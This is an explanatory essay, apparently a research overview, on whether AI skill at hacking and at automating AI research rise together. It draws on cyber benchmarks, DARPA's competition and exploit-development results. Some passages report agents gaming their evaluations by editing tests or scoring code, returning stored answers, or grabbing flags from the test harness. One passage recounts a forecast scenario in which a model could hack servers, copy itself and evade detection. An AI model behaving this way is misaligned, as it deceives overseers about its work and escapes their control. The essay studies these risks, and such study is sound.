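# Shared coding skill behind AI hacking and AI research automation

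## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A coding agent is a language model, a neural network that reads and produces text, run in a loop. It reads the files of a software project, writes code, runs commands and responds to the output until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Programmers use coding agents to write and repair ordinary software. Security specialists use the same agents to search programs for flaws that an attacker could use, and AI companies use them to build and run the experiments that lead to the next AI model.

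This double use has led to the claim that AI skill at hacking and at automating AI research will develop together, because both are largely coding. GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is a clear example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Fast Company Middle East reported that it was also the first model OpenAI rated "high capability" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) attributed the security concern to the "same capabilities" that make the model good at writing and testing code. It is hard to tell whether the two skills appeared together because of their nature or because of what OpenAI chose to train.

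### The parts of hacking and the parts of research

Hacking covers several jobs, and an AI system can be good at one and poor at another. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software that an attacker could use. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of inspecting a program's code for lines that would let someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to make the software do something unauthorised, such as run the attacker's own code. An intrusion is a whole attack on a network, in which the attacker gets in, moves between machines, and then steals or damages something.

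A model can be good at discovery but poor at exploitation. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, was good at finding flaws but had a success rate close to zero at developing exploits on its own. Starting from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

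The same team gave a coding agent a program, its source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, in an environment with no internet connection. In a typical run, the agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check the guess, adds debugging code if needed, and finally either reports a flaw or answers that none exists. Finding out why a training run went wrong, a common task in machine learning, involves much the same steps.

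AI research also has two parts, research engineering and research judgement. Research engineering means implementing experiments, running them, debugging them and speeding them up. Research judgement means choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing, and working out what the results show. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast of the next few years of AI, draws nearly the same line and calls judgement "research taste". It counts the design of experiments as engineering, though design also takes a lot of judgement. In its story, an AI system in January 2027 is almost as good as the best human experts at engineering, but its taste only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff.

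### How researchers measure these abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. Cybench, for instance, consists of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves. Once the best models come close to full marks, their scores no longer show which is better. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially reached that point on Cybench.

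Cybench uses capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security exercises where the solver must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is easy because it only requires checking whether the model produced the string. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

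A capture-the-flag task tests a skill in isolation, but an intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. Researchers test this with a cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes it may still fail against a well-guarded company.

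A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time. The estimate depends on the test conditions, which included a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes) per task, and the institute applies it only to tasks similar to the ones in its suite. Time horizons are still useful for comparing hacking with software work, because researchers can state both in minutes and hours of human effort.

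### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that hacking and AI research "go together" could mean any of three things. The weakest version, the shared-skill claim, is that both abilities draw on coding skill. The stronger same-time claim adds that the two abilities therefore arrive at about the same time. The strongest, the inseparability claim, is that an AI cannot have either ability without the other.

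Few people would dispute the shared-skill claim. The AI Security Institute describes software engineering as "a skillset related to cyber, but broader". Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "resembles software development". But people go on to infer the stronger versions of the claim, which don't follow from it.

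Suppose an AI system can hack once it has coding skill and security knowledge, and can do AI research once it has coding skill and research judgement. If it gains coding skill and security knowledge in 2025 but research judgement only in 2028, it can hack three years before it can do AI research, even though both require coding skill.

If security knowledge instead arrived in 2023, research judgement in 2024 and coding skill in 2026, AI hacking and AI research automation would both appear in 2026, because coding would be the last missing ingredient for each. Inferring shared timing from a shared skill therefore requires a further premise, that coding is what holds both back. Without that premise, the two could still arrive together, but only if their other ingredients happened to arrive at the same time.

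Even then the abilities might be separable. If the second set of dates held but a developer left everything about security out of the training, the model could do research but not hack, unless it was a strong enough coder to work out the security knowledge for itself. Most of the disagreement is about whether that would happen. Skills also come in degrees, and a model with superb coding skill might get by with little of the other ingredient.

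Inseparability may also hold in only one direction. Even if developers could not build a good AI researcher without also making it a good hacker, they might still be able to build a good hacker that is useless at research.

### Who has made the claim, and in what words

The best-known early statement of the claim is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, an invented company called OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the training environments that teach Agent-1 to code and browse the web on its own "also make it a good hacker". A training environment is a set of practice tasks in which a model improves by trial and error. In the story, hacking ability is a by-product of training for research. The quoted statement is a forecast, not an experimental result.

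A year later Anthropic described something similar in a real model. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, which emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

This is the strongest testimony for the claim, since it comes from the people who built and tested the model, but outsiders cannot inspect the training to check it. Even if the model wasn't "explicitly" trained to hack, a large set of ordinary programming tasks could contain plenty of security work that nobody had labelled as such. The sentence also lists reasoning and autonomy alongside code as sources of the hacking ability, so whatever hacking shares with other work may be wider than coding skill.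 And it connects general ability with hacking but doesn't mention AI research. The full claim also requires that the same improvements produce a good AI researcher, which is plausible for research engineering and much less obvious for research judgement.

The UK institute reached a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, the institute saw hacking ability as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a more guarded account, in which the institute reasons that further increases could follow quickly *if* the ability is emerging as a by-product. The conditional version seems safer to rely on, because testing a finished model does not show which part of its training produced the ability.

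Zhuo and colleagues come closest to asserting inseparability, at least in one direction. They argue that the risk comes from general reasoning and the ability to write code, so removing malware and vulnerable code from the training data, as some developers do to make models safer, doesn't address its source. A model that can reason about how a system works can infer the system's weaknesses without having seen an exploit, and a model with tools can look up whatever information it lacks. If they are right, the developer in the toy example fails.

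### The rival explanation

Perhaps AI hacking and AI research abilities rise together simply because developers pay to improve both. A company that wants a better model assembles practice tasks in many fields, including programming, security and machine learning, and trains one model on all of them. The next release then improves in all these fields, so its hacking and research scores can rise together even if the two abilities have no deep connection.

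There is direct evidence that at least one developer deliberately trains models in hacking skills. According to Fast Company Middle East, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Its release seemed to show the pairing clearly, but deliberate training explains it just as well. This evidence also weakens the by-product reading of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, because OpenAI may have trained that model on security tasks too.

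But the rival explanation does not easily explain the gain in the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said this coding model, released in December 2025, had stronger cybersecurity capabilities than any model it had released before. If direct training on finding vulnerabilities began only with GPT-5.3-Codex, the earlier gain came from either general improvement or some other kind of security training.

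Benchmark scores can also be read as evidence for or against a shared skill. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed top agent scores of 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair ordinary software, and only 28.9% on CyberGym, which asks them to trigger known vulnerabilities in large projects. Percentages on different tests are not strictly comparable, but Zhuo and colleagues explain that CyberGym requires understanding a whole project and security principles, not just fixing short functions. They also call for agents with special training in security, which would be odd if coding skill were enough. By June, however, Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially saturated. Better general models could have closed the gap, but so could security training.

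The two explanations make different predictions. If hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill, a model should become good at hacking as its coding improves, even without cyber-specific training (training on security tasks rather than general coding). If developers train the two skills separately, a model without that training should fall behind at hacking, and hacking scores should vary partly independently after adjusting for general ability.

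### Why the order matters

AI systems that can do research could help make AI safer, for example by running experiments on how to control or understand powerful models. It would be safer for this help to arrive well before dangerous hacking ability does, because companies could then use AI for safety research and strengthen their defences while the systems could not yet break into much. Companies may not get such a period if the two abilities arrive together, and if hacking arrives first, they would face the danger before they had the help.

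*AI 2027* shows what that last case could look like. It measures research help with a "progress multiplier", where 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. Agent-1 reaches 1.5, and its successor, Agent-2, reaches 3. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2 could also hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, so the company cannot have the tripled research speed without also having a model with these abilities. *AI 2027* specifies that the team has found an ability, not a wish to use it.

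Hacking ability also helps defenders, because software owners can use it to find flaws in their own software. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". How bad it would be for the two abilities to arrive together therefore depends partly on who gets to use the hacking ability first.

If the rival explanation is correct, developers could create the comfortable period by training models for research and leaving out security tasks, though they would give up a useful defensive tool and some customers. If the inseparability claim is correct, they don't have that option, and any company that wants an AI researcher has to be ready to contain a model that can hack. It also has to protect the model from outside hackers, because a model that speeds up research is worth stealing. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 would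 let China do its own AI research almost 50% faster, and OpenBrain's security at that point can stop only low-priority attacks from capable groups.

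## How the steps of hacking and of research engineering compare

Suppose a coding agent has two jobs. The first is to search an open-source library, which is public code that other programs build on, for a memory error, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The second is to speed up a script that trains a small language model without making the trained model worse.

Researchers test agents on both hacking and research engineering. Carlini and colleagues regularly run Anthropic's models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst crash each model can cause. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by Charnalia, Miller and colleagues, draws 19 research engineering tasks from a public contest to train GPT-2, an early language model, in the shortest time. In each task, the agent gets a record-holding script and has to reproduce the improvement that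 set the next record.

Step by step, the jobs look like this:

| Step | Finding a memory error | Speeding up a training script | Same skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read unfamiliar code | Trace where outside data enters and what handles it | Trace how the data, model and training loop fit together | Yes |
| Form a hypothesis | Perhaps the code accepts a length without checking it | Perhaps the processor sits idle while data loads | Same reasoning, different knowledge |
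| Write a test | An input that should trigger the error | A changed script with timing code | Mostly |
| Run it | Build the library and feed it the input | Start a training run | Yes, at very different cost |
| Read the output | Usually a crash or no crash | Two numbers that vary from run to run | Only in part |
| Revise | Refine the guess or drop it | Keep the change or undo it | Yes, while the next guess is obvious |

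Hacking and research engineering are most alike at the reading step. A large project holds more code than an agent can study closely, so the agent has to work out which parts matter. Carlini and colleagues have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, then start separate agents on the most promising files. An engineer with a slow script similarly uses a timing tool to find which functions take longest.

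The two kinds of agent need different knowledge to form a hypothesis. A security agent needs to know how programs mishandle memory, while a research agent needs to know what slows down a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training.

Writing and running the test is ordinary programming in both jobs, including the tedious parts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a research run in which four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. A hacking agent could run into the same problem when building an old library.

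The jobs differ more in how the agent interprets the output. In hacking, the same input usually either crashes the program every time or never does, although some flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally. A training run produces a time and a loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are), and both vary a little by chance. If a change seems to cut training time by 1%, the agent has to run the old and new versions several times to tell an improvement from luck.

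These similarities make it plausible that vulnerability discovery and research engineering share a skill. They don't show that practice at one improves the other, because a model could learn each from separate training.

### What each job needs beyond coding

The search for a memory error can end with a crash, but turning that crash into an attack takes further work. An exploit developer has to reason about what the computer's memory holds when the program fails, and about the protections that browsers and operating systems add to keep such failures harmless. Speeding up a training script doesn't require this skill, and a good bug-finder can lack it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

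In October 2025, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested seven leading models in *PACEbench* and found that none could get past cyber defences. But six months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written an exploit that broke out of a web browser's protective layers.

Intruders have to work on someone else's machines. A research engineer can restart a failed run and read every log, but an intruder may get only one attempt, sees only what the target's machines expose, and has to avoid setting off an alarm. The security-testing company Irregular tries to reproduce some of these conditions in *FrontierCyber*, where real systems keep their usual defences and nobody tells the model where to look.

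In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models that were good at individual steps, such as writing the right command or interpreting a log, but poor at strategy. They struggled to maintain a plan over thousands of interactions, to keep track of the network, and to change course at a dead end. A week-long research project also requires all of these abilities, so intrusion and research may share more than coding skill. Intruders also have to avoid detection, which has no counterpart in research.

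Research also requires choosing which experiments to run when computing time is scarce. Bug hunting can require less of this judgement, because a crash is easy to recognise. Carlini and colleagues launched a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system for under $20,000 and kept the successful ones. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

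A researcher can't search as freely when each experiment occupies expensive processors for days and gives an ambiguous result. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists agent errors such as running an experiment on very few samples and missing a trend in the data. Speeding up a short training script is one of the easier research tasks because the goal is fixed and each attempt gives an answer quickly.

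### Where automatic checks work and where they fail

Memory errors can be confirmed with unusual reliability. A tool called Address Sanitizer monitors a program as it runs and reports when the program misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues say such tools separate real flaws from imagined ones perfectly. They sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and all were real.

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but the flaw may be trivial. Carlini and colleagues therefore have a second agent discard trivial findings, and they send the most serious ones to human experts. The experts had reviewed 198 reports by April 2026, and their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. Some flaws, such as a mistake that lets the wrong person log in, may not cause a crash, which makes them harder to check. Code may still be unsafe even if an agent finds no flaws in it.

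Capture-the-flag tasks have a simpler check, whether the agent finds a hidden string (the flag), and it is easier to get around. For *Watching Agents Work*, a study for the security company ProjectDiscovery, Koyalwar ran agents against practice websites and read the logs. Half of the successful runs departed from the intended route. In six challenges, the agent got the flag without exploiting anything, once by making an ordinary purchase. In several runs, it took the flag from the testing equipment instead of the target, which a scoreboard would also count as a success.

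The checks for the training script are its running time and the model's loss on text it has not seen. A program can compare both with the original script's figures, so an agent can try hundreds of changes without asking anyone. But the agent may improve the figures without doing the intended task. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, saw this in software development and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code.

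The cheating can be quite open. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to learn the solutions of equations from data. The agent noticed that the instructions stated one exact solution and submitted that formula without reading the training data. In another case, the agent's program returned a stored answer, and the switch that enabled the real search was off during scoring. The agent explained this in its notes in the code.

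Even an honest measurement doesn't show whether an experiment was worth running. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts of research papers to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and human experts also rejected both final papers. But because both papers were bad, these results don't show whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

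Automatic checks also affect when models gain abilities. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can score the result, such as by crashes, captured flags, running times or losses. Vulnerability discovery and research engineering could therefore improve in the same months just because both are easy to score, which would look much like a shared skill to an outside observer. Evading real defenders and choosing good research questions could also lag together because both are hard to score.

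### What limits security agents

If hacking is largely coding, a good coding agent should hack fairly well without special tools. In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tools help. They ran ten models from seven providers on all 200 capture-the-flag tasks in *NYU CTF Bench* (2024). They also compared Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux, with Kali, a version for security testers on which they had installed more than 100 tools.

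Kali Linux raised the agents' success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Once agents had its tools, written tips for each category of task often made results worse. Results also depended heavily on the model. Claude 4.5 Opus did best with 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 52%.

The 9.5 points are small compared with the improvement over older systems. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the agent systems EnIGMA and D-CIPHER scored 13.5% and 19.0% on the same benchmark. Merves and colleagues built their system on D-CIPHER, and their best score is 40 points above D-CIPHER's. Better models probably account for most of that increase, though the new tools explain part of it and the public tasks may have been in the newer models' training data.

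Security tools and programming tools also overlap. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes EnIGMA as a software-engineering agent with interactive security tools added. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) lists debuggers among those tools, and programmers use them every day.

*Cyber Model Arena*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, tests models without special tools. It runs them in a simple loop with a single command-line tool and in standard coding programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all with general instructions. It has 327 challenges in four fields. An agent gets three runs per challenge, with 1,000 seconds for each run, and a program scores the result.

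Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the highest average score across the four fields, 77.2% on first attempts, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 71.2%. Argon did best at attacking web services through their programming interfaces (85.8%). It did worst at finding flaws in source code and exploiting known flaws (65.8%), although reading source code is the part most like everyday programming.

The program around the model also makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 59.3% in Claude Code but 42% in the simple loop. Neither set-up has security tools, yet this gap is wider than the one Merves and colleagues found between Ubuntu and Kali, though the two gaps come from different tests.

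Wiz sells protection against attacks like these, so it benefits when AI attacks look cheap and easy. Google, whose models top the table, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. Because a program did the scoring, there was little room to favour a model there, but Wiz chose the challenges and the time limit. Wiz removed security from the tools and instructions, but not from the models' training. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which came third, is a Google model made for security work. The results therefore show that a coding agent can hack without special security tools or instructions, but they don't show that it can do so without security training.

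Researchers outside the security business have found much the same. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared systems for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Unmodified Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly outperformed all the earlier specialised systems.

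Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tested Claude Code on capture-the-flag challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Almost everyone in an earlier study had failed to solve these challenges, even with eight hours and help from a 2025 chatbot. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The challenges had no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about whether the agent could stay hidden.

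Koyalwar read 54 failed runs by hand to find out why the agents failed, which success rates don't show. The agents had no source code or hints, only a short instruction to attack the website. In 46 of the runs, the agent had already attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. Only one run was a real failure to find the flaw.

Some of the mistakes were mundane. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because one character was wrongly encoded. Another read the correct host name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong host. A third named the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Better coding skill might prevent the encoding error, but it might not help the third agent, which had already identified the right technique.

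*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) had already found that a model's security knowledge does not imply that it can attack or defend. The 46 failures fit that finding, but they don't show that the agents had all the skill they needed, since some may have been poor at exploit development. Koyalwar says he can't yet separate models that lacked an ability from models that failed to use it on that attempt. Two of his measurements of the line between these groups differ about fivefold.

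The study also comes from a company in the security-tools business, which stands to benefit from Koyalwar's conclusion that the field needs better instruments for watching security agents. He says his results confirm Anthropic's by-product account, but watching finished models can't settle whether that account is right, and neither could the UK institute's tests.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an academic analysis of 28 systems that includes tests of five, reached a related diagnosis. Better tools and prompts fixed some failures, but others persisted with any tools and almost any model because agents could not judge how hard a task was while working on it. They spent too long on poor leads and ran out of working memory before completing the attack. The researchers were promoting a new agent designed to fix this problem. It took over four of five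 machines in a practice network, while earlier systems took over two.

### Research agents fail in similar ways

On the research side, the study by Fei and colleagues is the closest match to Koyalwar's. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks and ran eight combinations of model and agent program on each. Every run went from the first idea to a written report. An AI judge then checked the 800 runs for 45 types of failure and recorded 12,712 instances.

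Engineering faults, such as crashes and broken commands, made up only 7.9% of the faults. The share is low partly because just seven of the 45 fault types on Fei and colleagues' list count as engineering, but those seven would still make up about 16% if all types were equally common. Code that did not do what the report claimed, which occurred in 72.1% of runs, is not counted as engineering but reasonably could be.

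In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical problem in its own work, wrote it down, and still reported its original conclusion. This is much like the security agent that kept naming the right technique but trying something else.

The figure warrants some caution. The AI judge agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on the 50 runs that both labelled, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for this group of failures. The tasks also cover science in general, not just AI research.

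Kirgis and colleagues studied AI research directly, though on a much smaller scale. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for the model's own use. The agents did all the engineering the research required, although nine of the eleven colleagues of the team who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the original researchers graded the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

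The reasons resemble the planning failures of security agents. One research agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. Both agents left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent made the opposite mistake and spent the whole budget in just over two days. The analysis of 28 penetration-testing systems concluded that agents can't tell how much effort a task needs, and that diagnosis would fit all three runs.

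Agents in both fields also forget things. *MazeRunner* (2026), a study of penetration testing, reports that agents lose track of passwords they have already found. The research agents initially acknowledged rules about paper length and time for exploration, but later ignored them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the graders' reviews and many of the agents' logs, so others can check much of its interpretation.

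These weaknesses also appear in ordinary software work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an analysis of 9,374 runs on ordinary software tasks. Successful runs differed from failed ones in whether the agent gathered enough context and checked its work. In all three kinds of work, agents may therefore be limited by how well they keep track of a long task, notice what has gone wrong and act on it.

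If so, a developer that fixed this weakness would probably make the model better at both intrusion and research, even without improving its coding. But the research agents also relied on small or artificial datasets and misjudged what would count as a good answer. A security agent with a flag to capture doesn't have to make that judgment, because success is already defined as capturing the flag.

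## Vulnerabilities that AI systems have found and exploited

A capture-the-flag task always contains something to find. In real software, nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw, and most of a search turns up nothing. New finds in real software are still better evidence of ability than scores on old flaws because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a model may have read about an old flaw during training but can't have memorised one that nobody had reported.

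### Google's Big Sleep

Google's Project Zero security research team and Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep to search for vulnerabilities. In autumn 2024, it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The agent made the program crash but did not write an exploit.

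Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with a debugger and a tool for browsing source code. The team chose its starting points by collecting recent changes to SQLite and removing the trivial ones by hand. They then asked the agent whether each remaining change pointed to a similar problem elsewhere. The team thought this narrower task suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search. The flaw the agent found was only loosely related to the change it started from.

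The log of the successful run looks a lot like ordinary debugging. The agent's first test failed because it needed a component missing from the build, so the agent read the error message, searched the source code for a substitute and rewrote the test. It had only a vague idea of the flaw until the program crashed, and then it explained the cause clearly. General coding skill accounts for most of this, but the model's existing knowledge of SQLite also helped. The team thought it knew more about SQLite than they did.

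The team also tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought that a fuzzer designed for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as their agent was at that point.

In July 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported a different use of Big Sleep. Google's threat-intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. Their colleagues used the few clues available and Big Sleep to identify it. Here too, people had narrowed the search before the agent began. Google is the only source for the claim that an attack was coming.

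### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human involvement. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects so they could count both what the systems found and what they missed. They wrote most of the flaws for the competition so that no model could have seen them in training. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems in the semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. The systems also found a real bug in SQLite, which gave the Big Sleep team the idea to search SQLite.

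Seven systems competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, running for about 143 hours. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). The share found was 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal, though the two rounds used different projects. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws, which the organisers began reporting to the projects' maintainers. Each completed task cost about $152 on average.

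A good part of this success came from older tools. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, retested the planted flaws in a laboratory and found that fuzzing alone, with no language model, triggered 34 of the 63. It triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs must satisfy more elaborate rules.

The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing could not, and Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of that advantage. In 15 of those cases, the system received a recent code change and had to find what was wrong with it. Models also read source code to work out what kind of file a program expects, then wrote short scripts to produce such files. These are programming skills applied to security. But people also added security expertise, and four teams wrote guidance on particular types of weakness into their agents' instructions.

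The teams relied on language models to very different degrees. Theori, which came third, mainly used general models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and its team leader told reporters that the system would still work without its other parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Trail of Bits, which came second, used models only where traditional tools fell short. The fourth-place team had AI write over 90% of its system's code, so a coding agent helped build the hacking system as well as run it.

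Human engineering decided much of the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues think most of the gap in scores came from whether a system kept running. They estimate that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Two strong rivals stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks. Money mattered less. Each team had $50,000 to spend on language models, but all seven together spent only $82,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, perhaps partly because of the crashes.

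Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a general coding agent could repair the planted flaws. For each flaw, they gave Claude Code an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, for about $120 in model fees. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts read them and found that 20 were wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause.

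The competition gave points for crashes and patches, not for taking control of a program. Its results are therefore good evidence of how well AI systems could find and fix vulnerabilities in 2025, but they provide almost no evidence of how well those systems could develop exploits.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find software flaws, as Big Sleep and the DARPA finalists had, but the bigger change was in its ability to exploit them.

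Carlini and colleagues regularly test whether models can crash open-source projects drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously fuzzes such software, so many of the easy bugs are already gone. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. They grade the results from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a full control-flow hijack, where the attacker decides what the program does next.

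Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times, and each caused one crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4. It also fully hijacked ten separate programs, all with the latest patches.

The Firefox comparison measured only exploit development, using known flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. The test copied one part of Firefox without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

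Anthropic designed and ran both tests. A month later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two benchmarks that came mainly from universities. ExploitBench has 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and programs check how much control its exploit gains. ExploitGym has 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software. The model has up to two hours for each, and security defences are switched off.

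| Test | What counts as a success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, tiers 1 and 2 | A less serious crash | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz, tier 5 | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox | A working exploit | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench | Running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Running the attacker's code through the intended flaw | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws |

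Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's makers checked the results and transcripts. Every model they tested could trigger the flaws. In the standard set-up, only Mythos Preview could then run its own code, although one other model did so for two flaws using private tooling.

The less serious crashes slightly more than doubled, while working exploits went from very rare to common. A moderate improvement in general coding skill could have caused both changes, because an exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step exploit about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the exploit about 36% of the time. Training on exploits could also have caused the jump in working exploits, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

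Better tools or more attempts don't explain Mythos Preview's stronger results on ExploitBench and the OSS-Fuzz test. On ExploitBench, every model ran inside the same program with the same limit of 300 turns. In the OSS-Fuzz test, each model had one run per entry point. Mythos Preview may still have done more work in each run.

Models could have exploited some old flaws by recalling published material. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs in a few cases when they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) whose real exploits became public only after every model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

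On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited one of the flaws without error, using an approach that nobody had published. Seunghyun Lee, who helped make the benchmark, wrote that he and another specialist had once considered a similar approach and "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Skill at difficult engineering probably explains much of the model's success, but it also needed a good understanding of security to come up with the approach.

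### What Mythos Preview did in real software

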